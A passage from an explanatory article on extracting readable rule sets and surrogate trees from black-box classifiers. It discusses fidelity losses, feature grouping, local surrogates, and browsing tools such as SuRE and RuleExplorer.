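This is partly because the setting does not apply to leaves. Debian's copy of the manual for ranger, the program that grew the forests, defines it as the minimum size of a node "to split at". A separate setting controls the size of leaves, and its default for this type of forest is one case, according to the R Project's copy of the manual. Under these settings, ranger could split a node of 500 cases into one leaf of 499 cases and another of one.

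However, this cannot explain the 671 splits in this simulation. Every feature had ten equally likely values and was independent of the others, so any split would send roughly a tenth or more of a node's cases to each side. If the program could split only nodes with at least 500 of the 5,000 cases, it would run out of them after a few dozen splits, even if every split were as uneven as possible.

The forest must therefore have grown under a much weaker restriction than the stated one. In discussing the public data sets, Mairhöfer and colleagues say MRT's tree came from an "unconstrained" forest, which fits the tree's size better, but they do not explain the discrepancy. The finding that MRT can return unreadable trees still holds, but the results do not show how large its trees become when the forest has a 10% minimum.

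### Large models that imitate poorly

MRT's largest tree, which had 671 splits, also matched the forest's predictions less closely than any other method in the same simulation. MRT was again the least accurate match in a simulation with two subgroups of cases. A forest averages the predictions of hundreds of trees, which cancels out many of their individual errors, but a single tree keeps its errors however many splits it has.

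The 671 splits also tested all 100 features, though only eight affected the outcome. MRT best reproduced which features the forest used, so these tests may reflect the forest accurately. But an inspector would have to read hundreds of splits to see this, and could not rely on the tree to show what the forest would predict.

Node Harvest came closest to the forest's predictions in the same simulation. It typically used seven of the eight relevant features and none of the irrelevant ones. The linear model, which could also be large, did very well in simulations with linear effects. ART's tiny trees were among the poorer imitations when the task was to predict a number. So size alone did not reliably indicate how well a model imitated the forest, at least when the models had different forms.

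### Complexity that the count leaves out

The comparison could also favor models with uncounted size. SLIM agreed best with the forest on 23 of the 28 public data sets that involved predicting a number. Its trees had few splits, but each leaf contained a linear formula whose coefficients did not count as decisions. One of these data sets, on crime, has 102 features. A tree with ten leaves and a full formula in each would contain about 1,000 coefficients but count as having nine decisions.

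GUIDE had an even larger advantage. It often made no splits, which left a single linear formula for all the data and a count of zero. Mairhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that this zero is not comparable with the other counts, but it still entered the score they used to weigh accuracy against complexity:

score = *n* × log(mean squared error) + 2 × (number of decisions),

where *n* is the number of test cases and a lower score is better. The linear model pays two points for each coefficient, while GUIDE pays nothing for the coefficients in its formula.

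In two of the simulations, the linear model predicted the outcome most accurately, but GUIDE had the best score. GUIDE's advantage must therefore have come from the score's second term, the penalty on coefficients. A linear model with 77 coefficients has a penalty of 154 points, so with 1,000 test cases, its mean squared error would have to be about 14% lower than GUIDE's to equal GUIDE's score.

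## What a limit on rules costs, and ways to reduce the cost

Limiting the number of rules usually lowers fidelity, because the extracted model has fewer rules to cover the black box's exceptions. The loss depends heavily on the data. It can be a few percentage points, or so large that readers can learn almost nothing about the black box from the limited model.

### Small trees for sparse data

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, measured the loss on nine data sets. Seven record behaviour, such as the films people watched or the Facebook pages they liked, and two consist of text. The black boxes were logistic regressions. Ramon and colleagues treat these as black boxes when they have thousands of weights, although many researchers consider them readable.

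They fitted trees to the black boxes' predictions with a maximum depth of five, which allows at most 32 rules with five conditions each. The table compares these trees' fidelity with that of a model with no rules, which always predicts the more common class. The last column gives the fidelity of trees that test groups of features, a remedy discussed below.

| Data set | Prediction | Features | No rules (approximate) | Tree, original features | Tree, grouped features |
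|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movielens100 | Gender | 1,682 | 71% | 72.4% | 75.3% |
| Movielens1m | Gender | 3,883 | 72% | 75.5% | 78.9% |
| Airline tweets | Positive or not | 5,183 | 84% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Facebook | Gender | 5,357 | 68% | 75.1% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo Movies | Gender | 11,915 | 71% | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Ta-Feng supermarket | Age under or over 30 | 23,719 | 55% | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | About atheism or not | 41,356 | 96% | 96.4% | 96.1% |
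| Libimseti | Gender | 166,353 | 55% | 77.2% | 94.5% |
| Flickr | Popular picture or not | 190,991 | 63% | 63.2% | 83.7% |

On three of the data sets, the tree with the original features was less than two percentage points better than no rules. The worst case is Flickr, where the black box classifies about 37% of pictures as popular. Always predicting "not popular" would match the black box on about 63% of pictures, and the tree matched it on 63.23%.

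Ramon and colleagues also report an F-score, which shows how well the tree finds the cases that the black box puts in the positive class. If *P* is the share of the tree's "yes" predictions that match the black box, and *R* is the share of the black box's "yes" predictions that the tree reproduces, then

F = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

For Flickr, this was 0.84%. Even if every "yes" from the tree was correct, it found only about 0.4% of the pictures that the black box classes as popular. The likely reason is that a typical picture has only about 20 of the 190,991 features. A tree of depth five can test at most 31 features, and most pictures probably have none of them.

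The loss also matters to anyone who wants to replace the black box with the tree. On the Flickr data, the black box was 82.3% accurate and the tree 63.2%. On the Facebook data, the figures were 85.2% and 74.8%.

### When extra depth gains little

Fidelity generally rose with tree depth, but it hardly changed on Movielens100 and 20 Newsgroups. Ramon and colleagues suggest that in such cases one might as well choose an extremely simple explanation. This is reasonable for saving the reader's time, but a few rules may still describe the black box poorly. On both data sets, the tree was barely better than no rules. The black box classes only about 4% of newsgroup posts as about atheism, so a tree can reach about 96% fidelity without identifying any of them. The tree's F-score on the newsgroup data was 33%.

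Results for tabular data can be more encouraging. In an experiment in *ReasonX*, the black box was an ensemble of boosted trees that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. A surrogate tree of depth three, with at most eight leaves, had a fidelity of 92.1%. Fidelity rose to 94.0% at depth four and 94.8% at depth five, which allows 32 leaves, so a limit of eight leaves instead of 32 lowered fidelity by 2.7 percentage points.

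Small trees can also vary a lot from one sample to another. Ramon and colleagues drew ten random samples of the training cases, with replacement, and extracted a tree from each. For every pair of trees, they divided the number of features both used by the number at least one used. With the original features, the average ranged from 38% on Flickr to 6% on Movielens100. At 6%, two trees that each tested seven films would share fewer than one film on average. Larger trees tended to vary more, so a strict limit helps in this respect.

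### What average fidelity hides

Fidelity is an average over all cases, so rare cases have little effect on it. Suppose the lender's black box refuses every applicant from one small town, and 2% of applicants live there. A tree that omits this rule and is otherwise perfect has a fidelity of at least 98%. But the tree is wrong about every applicant whom the black box refuses only because of their address. If the number of rules is limited, a method that maximises fidelity will leave this rule out whenever another rule would correct more cases.

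*RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues against short rule sets because methods that reduce a large model to a few rules keep those that cover many cases and drop unusual ones, which often expose flaws. In one of its case studies, a random forest with 7,085 rules decided credit card applications. One rule approved young, single, unemployed applicants with low to medium incomes. It covered only one of about 517 applicants in the training data, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience, and a bank manager concluded that the recorded approval was a mistake. The rule could account for at most 0.2 percentage points of fidelity on the training data, so a method that selects rules by fidelity alone would gain almost nothing by including it in a short list.

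Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, proved for a simple setting that a small surrogate tree can fail to show even obvious discrimination by the black box. Such an omission can matter legally as well as technically.

Measuring fidelity separately for each rule helps somewhat. *ReasonX* can test a rule for an alternative outcome by drawing 10,000 artificial cases from the region the rule covers and running the black box on them. If the black box agrees with the rule on 98% of them, the reader knows that there are exceptions, but not what they are. The cases are also spread evenly over the region, ignoring correlations between features, so many may be unlike any real applicant.

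### The case for training a readable model directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin recommends training a readable model from the start when the stakes are high, so that people can read the model that actually makes the decision. If an extracted model agreed with the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. If it does not, it misdescribes the black box in some cases, and a reader who has only the extracted model can't tell which ones.

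A limit on rules strengthens this objection because it lowers fidelity. Mairhöfer and colleagues pointed out that even where the extracted model agrees with the black box, it may rely on different features.

The objection is weaker when a black box is already in use and the reader can't replace it. An auditor who trains a new model on past loans will learn about the loans, not about the bank's model. An imperfect tree extracted from the bank's model can still help her decide what to test. If the tree uses postcode, she can change the postcode in some applications and check whether the black box's decisions change. Her conclusion then rests on the black box's own predictions. However, she may never think to test for rules that the tree leaves out.

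There may also be no readable model that is accurate enough. Ramon and colleagues cite earlier research on behavioural data and text, including a comparison of 41 behavioural data sets, in which many features contributed to the predictions. Models that used fewer features, or stronger penalties on the weights, predicted less well.

Rudin's complaint about misdescription does not apply if the extracted model will replace the black box, as in the second of Zhou's two aims.

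All this assumes that the black box is better than a small readable model, and sometimes it isn't. On the Libimseti data, which record how users of a Czech social network rated each other's profiles, Ramon and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.7% for the black box and 94.4% for the limited tree with the original features. They conclude that this problem does not seem to need extraction, and that one should first check that the black box outperforms small readable models.

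The advice is sound, but the Libimseti figures are weak evidence for it because they are inconsistent. With two classes, whenever two models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The tree disagreed with the black box on 22.8% of cases, and their error rates add up to 22.9%, so they would almost never have been wrong about the same person, which is possible but unlikely. Another tree, which used groups of features formed by a different method, has a reported accuracy of 99.6% and a fidelity of 93.1%, meaning that it disagreed with the black box on 6.9% of cases. But if the black box was 82.7% accurate, the two must have disagreed on at least 16.9% of cases, so at least one of the published figures is wrong.

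### Grouped features and richer conditions

When single features cover too few cases, a tree can test groups of them instead. Ramon and colleagues call such groups "metafeatures" and form them as follows:

1. Use a technique called non-negative matrix factorisation to find features that tend to occur together.
2. Assign each feature to the group in which it has the largest weight.
3. For each case, calculate what share of its active features belongs to each group.
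4. Fit a tree to these shares, using the black box's predictions as labels.

They tried between 10 and 1,000 groups and kept the number that gave the highest fidelity on a separate set of cases. The black box still used the original features.

Grouping features raised fidelity on eight of the nine data sets, with an average gain of 6.05 percentage points across all nine. On Flickr, 30 groups raised fidelity from 63.23% to 83.69% and the F-score from 0.84% to 78.09%. The gain tended to be largest where the best group separated the black box's classes much better than the best single feature did. On the airline tweets, the best number of groups was 700, and the gain was only 0.3 points.

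The drawback of grouping features is that the reader has to work out what each group means, usually by looking at the features with the largest weights and guessing a common theme. With 30 groups, the average Flickr group had more than 6,000 features. Ramon and colleagues assumed that the groups are meaningful but did not test this with people. Groups can also hide the feature an auditor is looking for. In the Facebook tree, the average group had about 77 pages, so a rule about a group would not show whether a particular page that reveals ethnicity or religion affected the prediction.

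Experts can define categories that are easier to understand, but using them may lower fidelity. With 50 expert categories for Facebook pages, fidelity was 77.7%, between the results for the original features and the automatic groups. With 18 expert categories for the films in Movielens1m, fidelity was 71.5%, four points lower than with the original features and no better than with no rules.

Grouping did not reliably make the trees more stable either. The percentage of shared features rose to between 65% and 77% on the three data sets where the best number of groups was ten, but with 700 groups it was 18%, compared with 33% for the original features.

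Combining features by arithmetic can also reduce the number of rules. *ReasonX*, software for asking questions about decision trees, gives the example of a cup of water in a heated room. The water is liquid if the room temperature plus the heater's contribution is between 0 and 100 degrees. One rule with two conditions expresses this exactly, while a tree that tests one temperature at a time would have to approximate each boundary with a series of steps. The reader has to add the temperatures, but software can help with this. If the room is at −10 degrees, *ReasonX* can calculate that the heater must contribute between 10 and 110 degrees.

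Putting equations in a tree's leaves extends the same idea. These trees did well in the 2026 comparison of methods for random forests, but the number of rules doesn't reflect how complex the equations are.

### Separate models for regions and single cases

One can extract several small models that each describe part of the black box, rather than one that describes all of it. Lakkaraju and Caruana's BETA does this when the user asks for a model arranged around a feature such as smoking. At the extreme, a local surrogate describes the black box only near a single case. *ReasonX* compared local and global surrogate trees of depth three on five data sets, averaging the results across 100 cases per data set.

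| Data set | Fidelity, global tree | Fidelity, local trees | Rule length, global tree | Rule length, local trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 92.1% | 94.6% | 2.98 | 1.27 |
| South German credit | 76.7% | 95.2% | 2.93 | 2.03 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 98.3% | 87.4% | 2.97 | 2.93 |
| Credit card default | 92.1% | 99.4% | 3.00 | 2.56 |
| Australian credit | 90.5% | 99.1% | 2.28 | 1.64 |

The local trees had higher fidelity on four of the five data sets and shorter rules on all five. Their task is easier because a local tree only has to match the black box on cases similar to the one it explains.

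How similar those cases are depends on how the software generates them. In these experiments, the software varied only continuous features, such as income, and kept categorical features fixed. A local tree built this way cannot show that a different place of birth would have changed a decision, because every case in the neighbourhood has the same one. The neighbourhood can also be too narrow to include any case with a different outcome. On the South German credit data, *ReasonX* found what would have led to the opposite decision for 65% of cases with local trees and 77% with the global tree.

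Local trees also bring back the problem of too many rules for anyone who wants to understand the whole model. If each of 1,000 applicants gets a tree with eight leaves, an auditor faces up to 8,000 rules, and each holds only near one applicant. Local surrogates therefore suit the applicant much better than the auditor. It is still unknown whether applicants could use them, because *ReasonX* leaves user studies to future work.

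### Tools for browsing thousands of rules

Software can also help by organising a larger collection of rules. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) combines a moderately short rule set with an interactive display called SuRE. The method first divides each feature into a few ranges, such as low, medium and high, and fits a random forest to the black box's predictions. It follows each path in the forest until it reaches a rule that is short enough, covers enough cases and has high enough fidelity. From these candidates it repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most uncovered cases, then arranges the chosen rules in a tree so that rules with the same opening conditions share a branch.

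Yuan and colleagues compared this method with a single surrogate tree on ten data sets, requiring each rule to have a fidelity of at least 85%. On most of the data sets with two classes, the method covered nearly every case using rules with at most two conditions, while the single tree needed longer rules to cover as many. The new method usually produced more rules, but about 15 were enough on every data set but one. As the minimum fidelity approached 90%, coverage fell sharply.

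Two studies tested SuRE with people. In the first, 24 students with machine learning experience answered ten questions about the display, such as which rule a point represents. At least 22 answered each question correctly. This shows that people can learn to read the display quickly, but not that they can use it to judge a model.

In the second study, seven practitioners at a bank explored a model that predicted loan defaults, in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes. They almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time, even though the display included longer rules. They also often wanted to change a threshold and see the effect, which SuRE did not allow. The study is small, but it suggests that limiting the length of rules may hurt these users less than the lost fidelity implies, because they would not have used the extra conditions.

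RuleExplorer works with much larger collections. It takes all the rules in a random forest or a set of boosted trees and shows up to 80 at a time, a number Li and colleagues chose to suit the screen and the experts they consulted. To choose which rules to show, it balances agreement with the full model against an anomaly score for each rule. The score comes from a simple model that predicts a rule's class from its conditions. If that model gives the rule's actual class a probability of 10%, the anomaly score is 0.9. When users select any of the displayed rules and zoom in, the software picks another set from the hidden rules most similar to them.

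Li and colleagues tested the selection on 12 models with 2,126 to 52,455 rules. The first 80 rules agreed with the full model on 83.5% to 97.4% of test cases, at least as often as 80 rules from any of the three comparison methods, including the one behind SuRE. RuleExplorer's display puts conditions on the same feature in the same column. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) found that this layout sped up reading without reducing accuracy.

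In the credit card study, the bank manager and a data scientist examined the 20 rules with the highest anomaly scores. They attributed two to mistakes in the training labels and 16 to accidental patterns, such as approving people with a driving licence who also happened to have good incomes. After they corrected labels and added training cases, the forest's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.6%. Part of this gain may be circular, because most of the 500 test cases were artificial and labelled by the same two people, so a forest retrained on their corrections would match their labels more often.

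The six experts Li and colleagues interviewed were all fairly satisfied with RuleExplorer, but the researchers have not yet compared it with other tools in a user study. So it is unclear how many of these flaws the experts would have found with a different display, or with a fixed list of 80 rules that included the unusual ones.

Browsing also leaves users to choose which rules to read. At 80 rules per screen, the credit card forest would fill 89 screens. A model for predicting share prices in the second case study had 81,000 rules, which would fill more than 1,000 screens. In a collection of that size, a user can follow up a suspicion or start from the rules the software ranks as most unusual. But an auditor who has to confirm that no rule discriminates would still need to read them all or have a program search them.
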